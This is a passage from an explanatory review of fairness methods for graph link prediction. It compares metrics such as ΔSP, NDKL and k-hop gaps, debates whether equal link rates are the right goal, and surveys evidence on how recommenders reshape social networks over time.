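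| FairWire penalty, larger λ | – | – | 94.9 / 24.6 / 6.2 | 93.9 / 15.4 / 0.2 |

On Cora, the penalty reduced ΔSP from 27.0% to 4.8% but lowered AUC by about two points. FairDrop's ΔSP was slightly higher, at 7.9%, but it kept almost all of the accuracy. Its results varied more across the splits, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points compared with 0.2 for the penalty. The penalty did best on Citeseer, where it removed more than two thirds of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

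The results for Amazon Photo are much weaker. Even with the larger λ, ΔSP fell only from 32.7% to 24.6%. Cora and Amazon Photo have nearly the same edge ratio and assortativity, so the edge balance can't explain why the penalty worked so much better on Cora.

These results also provide little evidence about whether the edge balance of the original network causes the gap. With two groups, or several of equal size, a penalty of zero over the whole network means that same-group and mixed pairs have the same average predicted probability. A ΔSP of zero means the same thing. The penalty therefore trains the model almost directly on the measure that Kose and Shen use to evaluate it.

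### Correcting embeddings between rounds of averaging

Some methods, such as MORAL, do not change the edge balance. *FairProp*, by Kariotakis and Konar, corrects the embeddings instead. It starts from APPNP, in which an ordinary neural network first computes an embedding from each node's features. APPNP then averages the embeddings over neighbours for ten rounds, mixing in 10% of the original embedding each round.

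After every round, FairProp makes the group means equal. If h is the embedding of a person in group k, h̄ is the mean over everyone and h̄_k is the mean of the group, the new embedding is

$$h^* = h + \bar h - \bar h_k$$

In the office example, one round of averaging leaves the women with a mean of 0.70 and the men with a mean of −0.675. FairProp would subtract 0.6875 from every woman's number and add it to every man's, which gives both groups a mean of 0.0125. This adjustment takes little computation compared with the averaging and works for any number of groups.

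Correcting the means once, after the last round, would also make them equal, but it would move everyone in a group by the same amount. The smaller group would also move further. With groups of 70 and 30, it would cover 70% of the distance between the means. Correcting after every round lets the averaging spread the changes through the network, so people with many ties to the other group move less than people whose ties are mostly within their own.

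| | AUC, APPNP | AUC, FairProp | ΔSP, APPNP | ΔSP, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.8% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Citeseer | 88.5% | 87.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Pubmed | 95.7% | 94.2% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The gaps are small even without a correction, partly because of how Kariotakis and Konar define the groups. They number the article topics and put the even-numbered topics in one group and the odd-numbered topics in the other. Two articles in the same group therefore often have different topics, and there is little reason for one to cite the other. These figures can't be compared with FairWire's because FairWire treats each topic as a separate group.

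The accuracy of rival methods also differs between the two sets of experiments. On Cora, FairAdj had an AUC of 82.0% in Kose and Shen's tests and 91.5% in Kariotakis and Konar's. The FairWire penalty had an AUC of 92.2% in its own paper and 81.1% in the *FairProp* tests, where it reduced ΔSP to 0.0%. Each team found that its own method had the best trade-off. How each team grouped the nodes and tuned the rival methods probably accounts for some of the difference. In the generated networks of Marey and colleagues, the best method also changed from case to case.

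### Better balance or less information?

A model that gives every pair the same score has a ΔSP of zero and an AUC of 50%, so any method that destroys enough information will close the gap. Kariotakis and Konar show this in an experiment that adds a second penalty to FairProp, for differences between members of the same group. As they strengthened this penalty, ΔSP fell to zero, but only after AUC had collapsed. If the group means are equal and there are no differences within groups, everyone has the same embedding.

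A drop in ΔSP can be misleading even when AUC is stable. If Model X from the office example halved all its scores, its ΔSP would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The ranking would stay the same, so AUC would still be 93% and everyone would get the same recommendations. Averaged scores alone don't show whether an improvement is real, so it is worth checking the make-up of the recommended lists as well.

A useful control is to delete the same number of edges at random. Kose and Shen did this for adaptive deletion in 2022:

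| | AUC, random | AUC, adaptive | ΔSP, random | ΔSP, adaptive | ΔEO, random | ΔEO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.5% | 88.0% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 36.2% | 27.8% |
| Citeseer | 87.9% | 86.8% | 43.1% | 39.9% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Pubmed | 95.1% | 94.2% | 45.6% | 40.9% | 15.8% | 11.7% |

Adaptive deletion left the smaller gap on all three networks, so it matters which edges are deleted. But its advantage in ΔSP was only 7% to 15% of the gap, and on Citeseer it was within the usual variation between runs.

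Even this control doesn't fully separate the effect of changing the balance from the effect of losing information. Edges between articles on the same topic are probably more useful for predicting other citations than edges between topics, so deleting mostly same-topic edges can remove more information than deleting the same number at random. The lower AUC on all three networks fits this explanation. A stricter test would delete random edges until AUC fell to the same level and then compare the gaps.

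*FairWire* doesn't compare its results against deleting edges at random. Lost information alone still can't easily explain FairDrop's result on Cora, since ΔSP fell by 19 points and AUC by only 0.3. But some of the drop in ΔSP could come from scores being lower or closer together, which random deletion might also cause.

Kose and Shen's experiments with generated networks are a better test of whether the balance of the training edges matters. They applied the FairWire penalty to the diffusion model that generates the network, then trained an ordinary, unpenalised link predictor on the result. On Cora, ΔSP fell from 35.7% with the unpenalised generator to 12.9%, while AUC fell only from 87.3% to 86.5%. A plot of one generated network shows a much more even mix of within-group and between-group edges. On Citeseer, a moderate penalty reduced ΔSP from 37.6% to 18.4% and lowered AUC by less than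 a point. A penalty ten times as strong reduced ΔSP to 7.0%, but AUC fell to 83.5%, so lost information probably explains part of the further drop in ΔSP.

Changing the balance can therefore narrow the gap, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. FairProp nearly closed the statistical parity gap without changing any edges, while FairLP made the densities equal and still left substantial gaps.

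## Whether equal link rates are the right goal

Most of these methods try to bring the statistical parity gap, ΔSP, to zero. *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) shares this aim and learns an altered training graph that minimises the difference in link probability between same-group and different-group pairs. Critics of this goal mainly object that equal rates can harm marginalised people and that ΔSP overlooks other kinds of unfairness.

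### The case for equal rates

Supporters of dyadic fairness, including Li and colleagues, want recommendations to counter segregation and widen people's access to contacts. A 2022 post reviewing their paper on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference, gives an example. Suppose David responds to an advertisement for a software engineering job, and the site then shows it to everyone it predicts is connected to him. If the site predicts that David is linked to Adam but not to Sophia, Adam sees the advertisement and Sophia doesn't. If it predicts links at the same rate within and between groups, Sophia has a better chance of seeing it.

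The site could also fix this by ignoring predicted friendships when it advertises jobs. The argument for equal rates is stronger when the site recommends contacts, because the predicted links are then the service it provides.

McPherson and colleagues found that where people live, study and work usually affects their ties more than personal choice does. This weakens the argument that unequal link rates simply reflect whom people like, since someone with no friends in another group may never have had the chance to make any. Equal rates would offer them a chance that a model copying existing ties would not.

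### People who look for their own group

The ICLR blog post objects to equal link rates because many marginalised people rely on safe spaces online. Recommending them users or news sources that promote homophobia or racism can cause severe psychological harm and violate their privacy. Many people who feel isolated offline also go online to find others who share their identity, and equal link rates make this harder.

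Supporters can answer the point about hostility by noting that dyadic fairness constrains average rates, so a site can keep hostile users out of someone's recommendations and suggest other people from those users' group instead. But this doesn't help people who want to meet members of their own group. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, including 200 in a minority, and suggests about ten contacts to each user. If every pair is equally likely to be suggested, a minority member will see one fellow member in every five lists, on average.

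In practice, ΔSP can stay close to zero in much more extreme cases than this. If the platform suggested minority members to each other 25 times as often, each would see about five fellow members, but ΔSP would rise only from zero to 0.00001, about 1% of the overall suggestion rate of about 0.001. The rise is so small because only one in 2,400 of the platform's same-group pairs is a pair of minority members.

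A site also has to know which groups people belong to before it can equalise their link rates. The blog post points out that privacy laws often prevent sites from learning this, that disclosing a disability or queer identity can be dangerous, and that fixed categories don't suit people whose identity changes over time.

### What pooled pairs hide

ΔSP can hide neglect of a small group as easily as it can hide extra help. Take a network with groups of 70 and 30, and suppose a model recommends pairs at these rates:

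| Kind of pair | Pairs | Rate | Recommended pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the larger group | 2,415 | 0.118 | 285 |
| Inside the smaller group | 435 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the groups | 2,100 | 0.100 | 210 |

The average rate over all 2,850 same-group pairs is 285/2,850, or 0.100, so ΔSP is almost exactly zero. But the model never recommends two members of the smaller group to each other. Members of the smaller group also get fewer recommendations overall, seven each compared with about eleven in the larger group.

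Here the larger group's rate has to be slightly higher to make up for the zero. With groups of 90 and 10, this isn't necessary, because pairs inside the smaller group are about 1% of same-group pairs. A model that recommended none of them, and recommended all other pairs at a rate of 0.10, would have a ΔSP of 0.001.

The obvious remedy is to compare every combination of groups separately. Spinelli and colleagues did this in *FairDrop* in 2021 and found these "sub-group" gaps especially hard to reduce. Every method they tried made very unfair predictions on Cora by this standard. One difficulty is that the number of combinations rises from three for two groups to 28 for Cora's seven topics (Spinelli and colleagues, *Drop Edges and Adapt*). The largest difference among 28 rates will usually be sizeable even by chance.

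Requiring equal rates for every combination would also stop the platform with 200 minority members from introducing them to each other more often. The stricter rule protects small groups from neglect but strengthens the blog post's objection.

### Three kinds of pair in a ranked list

Mattos and colleagues also separate the two kinds of same-group pair. They think recommendations should contain the three kinds of pair in the same proportions as the network's existing edges, rather than at equal rates, and that no kind should dominate the top of the list.

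They argue that people mostly look at the first few suggestions in a ranking, while ΔSP ignores order. Suppose every same-group pair scores 0.51 and every mixed pair scores 0.50. ΔSP is only 0.01, but all the same-group pairs rank above all the mixed ones.

To take order into account, Mattos and colleagues use a measure called NDKL. It compares the mix of pairs in the top k places, π̂_k, with a target mix π, for every k up to the list's length n:

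$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{KL}(\hat\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The weights 1/log₂(k+1) are largest at the top of the list, and Z is their sum.

Their method, MORAL, builds a list in three steps:

1. Train three link predictors, each on only one kind of pair.
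2. Rank the candidates of each kind by score.
3. Fill the list from the top. For each place, take the best remaining candidate from whichever kind brings the list so far closest to the target mix.

Suppose the target is 50% pairs inside group A, 30% inside group B and 20% mixed (M). For a list of ten, MORAL uses the order A, B, M, A, B, A, A, M, B, A, which has an NDKL of 0.20. Listing the five A pairs first, then the three B pairs and then the two mixed pairs keeps the same composition but raises the NDKL to 0.51. No list can reach an NDKL of zero with this target, because the first place holds only one kind of pair, although Mattos and colleagues give zero as the lowest possible value.

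They tested MORAL on six networks. Each entry below gives NDKL, where lower is better, and the share of the top 1,000 pairs that were true links.

| Network | MORAL | Fairwalk | FairLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.04 / 95% | 0.06 / 96% | 0.18 / 99% |
| Credit | 0.01 / 100% | 0.06 / 100% | out of memory |
| German | 0.03 / 96% | 0.11 / 94% | 0.06 / 97% |
| NBA | 0.02 / 80% | 0.06 / 55% | 0.20 / 86% |
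| Pokec-n | 0.03 / 98% | 0.07 / 100% | out of memory |
| Pokec-z | 0.04 / 98% | 0.07 / 100% | out of memory |

MORAL had the lowest NDKL on every network, as expected, because it chooses each entry to match the target that NDKL measures. The predictors' scores affect only which pair of a given kind appears, so any predictors would produce the same sequence of kinds until one kind ran out of candidates. The precision figures are more informative, and they show that MORAL usually lost little accuracy.

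The experiments also show how much ΔSP can miss. On the Credit network, Graphair, a method that learns to alter the graph and its features, had a ΔSP of 0.00 but an NDKL of 0.67. The two measures disagreed in the other direction on the NBA network, where MORAL had a ΔSP of 0.07 and Fairwalk had a ΔSP of 0.00.

MORAL prevents the model from exaggerating homophily, but its weakness is that its target preserves the homophily already in the graph. In the 100-node graph, 60% of edges are inside the larger group, 20% are inside the smaller group and 20% are between them, so MORAL would recommend pairs in those proportions. Under uniform mixing, 42% of edges would be between groups. In the Pokec networks, only 5% of edges are between groups, so only 5% of the pairs MORAL recommends would be too.

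Copying the network's mix of ties can reproduce the neglect that Mattos and colleagues warn about. In Graph C, the earlier variant in which no two members of the smaller group have a tie, the target for such pairs would be zero, so MORAL would never recommend members of the smaller group to each other. Developers could avoid this by choosing another target, since the algorithm accepts any mix, but they would have to decide which mix is fair.

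### Distance in the network

MORAL makes one list for the whole network, and a list with a fair overall mix can leave most people out. A list of 1,000 pairs can include at most 2,000 people, or 3% of the members of Pokec-n.

In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) argue that a model made to predict more mixed links will predict the most plausible ones, which lie where the groups already mix. Someone with friends in both groups then gets more mixed suggestions, while someone deep inside one group gets none. ΔSP counts a mixed suggestion the same whoever receives it. It also averages over pairs at all distances, so opposite biases among near and distant pairs can cancel out.

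They therefore measure fairness separately at each distance k, the number of steps on the shortest path between two people. If N_k(v) is the set of people exactly k steps from v, the exposure of v to group s is

$$f_s^{(k)}(v) = \frac{1}{|N_k(v)|}\sum_{\substack{u\in N_k(v)\\ u\in s}} h(v,u)$$

where h(v, u) is the predicted probability of a link. They average this exposure over the members of each group, leaving out anyone who has nobody at that distance. The k-hop gap is the largest difference between any two groups' average exposure to the same group. Everyone in a group counts equally, so a few people who bridge the groups can't dominate the result.

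Under this definition, even a model that gives every pair the same score has a k-hop gap, equal to that score times the imbalance in who is k steps away. In the office network, a model that scores every pair 0.5 has a gap of 0.17 at distance two. This is consistent with the results for Citeseer, where three fairness methods with an AUC of about 50% had a ΔSP of zero and identical k-hop gaps, from 0.30 at one step to 0.10 at six.

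The problem is worse at distance three in the office network. Five pairs, such as Ada and Gus, are three steps apart, and all five pair a woman with a man. No woman is three steps from another woman, so the model can equalise exposure to women only by scoring all five pairs zero. Three-hop fairness would rule out the suggestions that could connect the segregated parts of the network. Larger networks usually have both kinds of pair at every distance, but one of the toy networks that Marey and colleagues analyse has nearly the same pattern.

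In experiments on real networks, the imbalance was largest among direct neighbours, though some networks had another peak at a greater distance. In the network of political blogs, that peak was at four steps. Predictors usually had their largest gaps at the distances where the network was most imbalanced. Some of this agreement is automatic, because even a predictor that gives every pair the same score reproduces the imbalance.

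Marey and colleagues then added edges to reduce the imbalance at one distance and measured how it changed at others. In the network of political blogs, reducing the imbalance at two steps also reduced it at one step but increased it at three.

Finally, they adjusted trained models' scores for pairs at a chosen distance. The first three rows use a graph convolutional network and the last two use node2vec. Each entry gives the value before and after the adjustment.

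| Network | Distance | k-hop gap | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 1 | 0.56 → 0.10 | 89% → 89% | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Political blogs | 2 | 0.29 → 0.04 | 89% → 61% | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.40 |
| Political blogs | 4 | 0.22 → 0.04 | 89% → 88% | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.09 → 0.09 |
| Citeseer | 2 | 0.39 → 0.06 | 74% → 72% | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.08 → 0.18 |
| Pokec | 2 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 79% → 77% | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.02 |

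The improvement at distance one doesn't reduce accuracy because pairs one step apart already have a tie, so a recommender wouldn't suggest them anyway. Distance two matters far more, since many new ties join friends of friends. There the adjustment ruined the predictor for political blogs but lowered AUC by only about two points on Citeseer and Pokec.

### Well-connected members of a group

Equal rates can also hide differences between members of the same group. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024) point out in *Networked Inequality* that a model could predict within-group and between-group links at the same rate but predict them only for people who already have many ties.

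They show that graph convolutional networks tend to favour such people, because these networks scale each neighbour's contribution by both people's degrees. Suppose there are few ties between groups and short walks quickly reach most of a group. After a few layers, the weight of person j's features in person i's embedding is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}{\text{sum of degrees in the group}}$$

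where d_i and d_j count only ties within the group. Everyone's embedding then points in nearly the same direction, with a length proportional to √d_i. The dot product for two members is therefore roughly proportional to √(d_i d_j). If one computer scientist has nine ties within the field and another has four, the first scores 1.5 times as high when paired with the same colleague.

This formula predicted the models' scores well on most of ten real networks, including citation, collaboration and social networks. The same theory predicts that degree has no effect within a group for models that average neighbours without adjusting for both degrees, but the experiments supported this less well.

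A model that favours popular people may be accurate, since they tend to form more ties. Subramonian and colleagues are concerned about cases in which popularity results from discrimination. In their example, men in computer science have more collaborators within the field than women do, so the model recommends men more often and women lose influence. Comparing links within and between academic fields would not reveal this.

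Their measure compares the average scores of two subgroups, such as men and women, for pairs within one larger group. Adding it to training as a penalty halved the gap in a citation network, from 0.145 to 0.072, and lowered AUC from 77.8% to 74.1%. In the German credit network, the gap fell from 0.045 to 0.012 and AUC fell from 91.2% to 87.6%. But with plain averaging, the strongest penalty raised the gap in the German network from 0.015 to 0.029.

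*Mitigating Degree Bias in Signed Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends this concern about degree to networks with positive and negative ties, and penalises models whose predictions of a tie's sign differ between people with many ties and people with few. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey and colleagues classify differences between groups by whether they concern the pattern of ties or the flow of information along them. A developer could use this classification to check for problems that neither homophily nor degree captures.

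### Equal rates and equal error rates

Even if everyone agreed on which pairs to compare, equal rates would generally conflict with equal error rates. Let t be the share of a kind of pair that truly has a tie. If a model finds a share a of the true ties and wrongly predicts a tie for a share b of the other pairs, its rate of predicted links is

$$t\,a + (1-t)\,b$$

If a and b are the same for same-group and mixed pairs, the difference between the two rates is

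$$(t_{\text{same}} - t_{\text{mixed}})(a - b)$$

This is zero only if true ties are equally common among both kinds of pair, or if a equals b, which means the model can't distinguish ties from non-ties.

In the 100-node graph, 14.0% of same-group pairs and 4.8% of mixed pairs have a tie. A model that finds 80% of ties and wrongly predicts a tie for 5% of the pairs without one would predict ties for 15.5% of same-group pairs and 8.6% of mixed pairs. To equalise these rates without losing any correct predictions, it would have to predict about 146 more mixed ties that aren't in the data. The share of mixed pairs without a tie for which it wrongly predicts one would rise from 5% to 12%.

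ΔEO would still be zero, because the model would still find 80% of both kinds of tie. Equal rates and equal opportunity are compatible here, but only if the model makes more errors on unlinked mixed pairs, which would violate the stricter requirement of equalised odds.

The change also makes predicted mixed links less reliable. Before it, 72% of predicted same-group links and 44% of predicted mixed links are real. Afterwards, only 25% of predicted mixed links are real. The ICLR blog post notes that equal rates, equal error rates and equal reliability are mutually exclusive except in degenerate cases. It also warns that a model can have equal rates even if it picks mixed links at random, a more extreme version of Model Y.

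How much this matters depends on whether those 146 extra predictions are mistakes. According to the blog post, records of who has a tie often carry past bias, so accuracy on them is an unfair standard. If a woman and a man have no tie because they never met, suggesting them to each other is what supporters of equal rates want. If they met and weren't interested, the suggestion wastes their time. These cases look the same in a stored network, but a platform could make the suggestions and record how many people accept them.

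## How recommended links change the network over time

Each accepted suggestion becomes a new edge, so a recommender gradually changes the network it learns from. The process is a loop:

1. The platform trains a link predictor on the current edges.
2. The predictor scores unlinked pairs, and the platform recommends those with the highest scores.
3. People accept some recommendations and ignore the rest.
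4. The accepted recommendations become edges, and the platform trains the next predictor on the enlarged network.

In the 100-node graph, 400 of the 500 edges (80%) are within groups. If people accept M recommendations and a share p of those are within groups, the new within-group share is

$$\frac{400 + pM}{500 + M}$$

When people accept recommended links, the network's share of within-group links moves towards the share among the accepted links. Suppose a network has 500 links, 80% of them within groups, and people accept 100 recommendations. If 90 of the new links are within groups, the network's share rises to 81.7%. If 70 are, it falls to 78.3%, so a recommender can favour same-group pairs and still make the network more mixed. The network becomes more segregated only if more than 80% of accepted recommendations are within groups.

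The value of p depends on which recommendations people accept as well as which ones the software makes. If 70% of recommendations are within groups, and people accept 30% of those but only 15% of recommendations between groups, then 82% of accepted recommendations are within groups. In a network where between 70% and 82% of links are within groups, that share would rise even though the recommendations were more mixed than the existing links. The value of p also depends on the length of the list, because the top of a ranking is often more one-sided than the rest.

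Recommending same-group and mixed pairs at equal rates would change the network slowly. The graph has 2,450 unlinked same-group pairs and 2,000 unlinked mixed pairs, so 55% of recommendations would be within-group. If people accepted both kinds equally often, the within-group share of edges would be 76% after 100 new edges. After 500 new edges, which would double the number of edges in the network, the share would still be 67.5%, compared with 57.6% under uniform mixing.

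In practice, p can change each time the platform retrains the predictor. If a more segregated network leads to more one-sided recommendations, the share can keep rising.

### Choice homophily and induced homophily

Perez and colleagues try to separate two sources of homophily in such a loop. Choice homophily comes from people's characteristics, such as interests or social position, and would exist regardless of the current network. It doesn't have to be a conscious preference. Induced homophily comes from how the network develops, for example when friends introduce their friends to each other or software keeps showing people similar contacts.

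To tell them apart, the researchers use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. For one kind of pair, such as two women, the rate of interactions at time t is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}$$

The baseline μ is the rate of spontaneous interactions and represents choice. Each earlier interaction, at time t_i, adds α to the rate, and this addition fades at speed β. Each interaction therefore directly triggers α/β others on average. If that number is below 1, the rate settles at μ/(1 − α/β). In the full model, interactions in one kind of pair can also trigger interactions in another kind.

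Two invented networks show why a snapshot is not enough. Rates are per day, and β is 1.

| | Spontaneous rate, within / between | Triggered per interaction, within / between | Total rate, within / between | Within-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 80% |
| Network B | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.625 / 0 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 80% |

These networks could end up with the same edges. They would then have the same assortativity, and a predictor trained on either would have the same ΔSP. But without reinforcement, Network A would stay at 80%, while Network B would fall to 60%. The networks differ only in the timing of interactions, because within-group interactions in Network B come in bursts and between-group interactions don't.

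A cumulative count also reacts slowly to change. If 80% of the first 1,000 interactions are within groups but only half of the next 100 are, the cumulative share is still 77%. Perez and colleagues therefore propose "instantaneous bias", the within-group share of current interaction rates. In this example, it would drop to about 50%.

### Estimating the two sources

Perez and colleagues make strong simplifications when estimating α, fixing β at 1 and assuming that interactions of one kind never trigger interactions of another kind. They then choose the values of α that make the observed sequence of interactions most likely.

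The paper's example of a professional network suggests that it can matter whether a model ignores how interactions between one kind of pair prompt interactions between another. Spontaneous interactions occur at a rate of 0.8 between men, 0.5 between women and 0.2 between a man and a woman, so 87% are within groups. With the example's triggering values, the long-run share is also 87%, because within-group interactions prompt some mixed ones. Without this triggering across kinds of pair, the share rises to 92%.

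They estimate μ as the number of interactions divided by the length of the period. This works only for a period without reinforcement. In Network B it would give the total rates, 1.6 and 0.4, so all the homophily would appear to come from choice. Their simulations avoid this problem by starting with a phase without a recommender, but real platforms rarely provide one.

In the main simulation, 300 people belong to three groups. They first form ties according to their group, their popularity and interests unrelated to their group. A link predictor then takes over suggesting ties. In some runs the researchers retrain it midway. The table gives instantaneous bias and ΔSP, averaged over ten runs.

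| Predictor | Bias, no retraining | Bias, retraining | ΔSP, no retraining | ΔSP, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| CrossWalk | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| UGE | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeBayes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Node2vec | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FairDrop | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Perez and colleagues conclude that retraining amplifies homophily when a model has no fairness constraint, but their results don't fully fit this. Homophily hardly changed with node2vec, which has no such constraint, and increased most with CrossWalk, which is supposed to bring groups together. The CrossWalk figures are uncertain because the paper's appendix shows almost uniform reinforcement for CrossWalk and strong within-group reinforcement for UGE. This doesn't match the table, so the two methods' results may have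 been swapped somewhere.

The table compares predictors with one another but not with a network that kept growing without a recommender. It can show that the choice of predictor matters, but not how much homophily any predictor added.

Under the theory, the closer α/β is to 1, the longer the network takes to settle after a change. At 0.9, it takes four times as long as at 0.6. A method that encourages mixed ties can increase total reinforcement, so a short trial may end before the method's effect is clear.

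Perez and colleagues also studied real data, using political retweets among 70,384 accounts in Germany in 2021. Instantaneous bias was high throughout and peaked in July, well before the September election. They make no causal claim about the peak. The high level partly results from how they defined the groups. They used an algorithm to find sets of accounts that often retweeted each other, then labelled the sets left-wing or right-wing, so most retweets would be within groups almost by construction. The data also don't separate the effect of Twitter's recommendations from other kinds of reinforcement.

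### Who becomes more visible

Recommendations can also change which group holds the most popular positions. Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018) studied this in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, using a mathematical model and Instagram data.

In the model, each newcomer joins the minority with probability r and the majority otherwise. Newcomers either pick a contact at random or copy one of another person's ties, and copying favours popular people. They always accept a contact from their own group, but accept one from the other group only with probability ρ, and otherwise try again. The version with recommendations also links existing members to people two random steps away, with the same acceptance rule.

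The theorem requires a true minority (0 < r < ½) and some homophily without complete separation (0 < ρ < 1). The number of people with k ties is then roughly proportional to k^(−β) in each group, where β is now an exponent and a larger value means fewer very popular people. Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, gives the order of the exponents as

$$\beta_{\text{rec}}(\text{minority}) > \beta(\text{minority}) > 3 > \beta(\text{majority}) > \beta_{\text{rec}}(\text{majority})$$

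The minority is already under-represented among the most popular people, and recommendations widen the gap. Suppose the exponents are 3.2 for the minority and 2.8 for the majority without recommendations, and 3.4 and 2.6 with them. Each time the number of ties needed to count as popular rises tenfold, the ratio of minority to majority members among popular people falls by a factor of 2.5 without recommendations and 6.3 with them.

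The Instagram data are from 2014 and 2015, before the site introduced suggested accounts, according to The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a blog summary of the study. The researchers calculated what two standard recommenders would have suggested, but did not observe the effects of real suggestions.

Women were 54% of users, so the theorem about minorities doesn't explain why they lost visibility. According to the blog summary, they lost it because men favoured other men more strongly than women favoured other women. NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* reports that among the 0.1% of users with the most likes and comments, women were 52% but received only 26% of the recommendations. The Swaddle's *The Sexism in Your Favorite Algorithms* gives women's share of this group as 54%.

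### Simulations of repeated recommendations

Later simulations support the idea that relative homophily matters, as well as group size. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* criticises the theorem's strong assumptions, including its reliance on one kind of random-walk recommender. The paper tests four recommenders on versions of a network of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, divided into two age groups. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of users received three suggestions.

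Homophilic minorities received a growing share of the recommendations, even when the majority was also mildly homophilic. A minority whose ties were mostly to the majority received less than its share. Even when a minority gained, the gain could go to very few of its members. In one network with a small homophilic minority, the most popular 1% of the minority received over 75% of its exposure after five rounds. The rule for accepting suggestions made little difference, but none of the rules let people prefer their own group.

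*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) tested five recommenders for 30 rounds on generated networks of 1,000 people, with a 30% minority. In each round, everyone accepted one suggestion and dropped a random tie. When one group was homophilic and the other mostly linked outside itself, three recommenders based on nearby ties and random walks increased the share of the homophilic group's ties that stayed within the group. Node2vec made the two groups' within-group shares more alike. So whether repeated recommendations increase segregation depends on both the starting network and the recommender.

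A predictor does not always worsen an existing imbalance in its first round. Lu and colleagues added predicted links equal to 4% of the edges in their GitHub network. Developers from developed and developing countries were spread differently across the detected communities, and the added links reduced this difference from 41.9% to 38.2%. Adding the same number of random links lowered it more, to 35.7%.

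These studies mostly compare a network with its earlier state, which can be misleading. Suppose people in the 100-node graph accept 100 recommended links, 70 of them within groups. The within-group share of edges falls from 80% to 78.3%. If they had instead made 100 ties on their own, 60 of them within groups, the share would have fallen to 76.7%. Segregation therefore fell, but by less than it would have without the recommender.

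Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, simulated the same growing network with and without recommendations. Newcomers met strangers and then friends of friends, so a recommended tie could lead to further ties that nobody had recommended. Some effects lasted after the recommendations stopped, and some reversed. Recommending friends of friends made the number of ties per person more equal at first but much less equal later.

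### Evidence from real platforms

A platform can't easily measure these effects by showing recommendations to a random half of its users. If Ada sees a recommendation and adds Emil, Emil gains a tie even if he is in the half that sees no recommendations, and Ada's friends become his friends of friends. Comparing the two halves therefore doesn't show how the network would differ with and without the recommender.

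In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared Twitter just before and after it launched its "Who to Follow" recommendations in July 2010. The number of new ties rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Users with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, compared with about 15% faster for users with fewer than ten. The share of new ties that linked a user to a friend of a friend rose from 72% to 75%.

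In later data from 2015, Twitter recommended the most popular users less often per follower than other users, but people were over three times as likely as average to accept those recommendations. This is good evidence that a deployed recommender changed a network and that people's choices shaped the change. Su and colleagues did not measure differences between demographic groups.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied political groups in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*. In late 2022, they created 20 Twitter accounts that each began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Half then followed everyone Twitter recommended, and the other half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. The table gives the share of followed accounts that leaned towards the candidate's party, and the share for a sample of the candidates' real followers.

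| Candidate's party | Accounts following recommendations | Accounts following retweets | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Republican | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |

The accounts that followed recommendations had the most politically mixed contacts, although those contacts were also more densely linked to one another. Twitter's recommender was therefore less one-sided than the choices of people already in the network. But 20 accounts is a small sample, and the accounts that followed recommendations accepted every suggestion, whereas real users might have accepted mainly those that matched their politics.

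Sun and Taylor (2019), in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, randomly varied whether people viewing a stranger's profile on a large social network saw what they had in common, such as a hometown or employer. Across more than 50 million pairs, seeing something in common made a friendship more likely, which shows that people respond to similarity itself and not only to having mutual friends. The effect was strongest for pairs with little in common, at 7% to 10%, so pointing out similarities may help connect different groups. The experiment did not vary which profiles people saw.

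Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on IBM's internal social network in which several recommenders reduced homophily between groups. This is the most direct evidence that recommenders don't always segregate groups, but it comes from one company, and each algorithm served only about 600 people.

No published field study appears to have measured how a recommender changed gender or ethnic homophily across a whole platform over repeated retraining. Such a study would need records of which suggestions people saw and accepted, and similar communities without the recommender for comparison. Outside researchers seldom have either. By 2024, Twitter had restricted access to its data so much that researchers could no longer repeat Duskin and colleagues' small audit.
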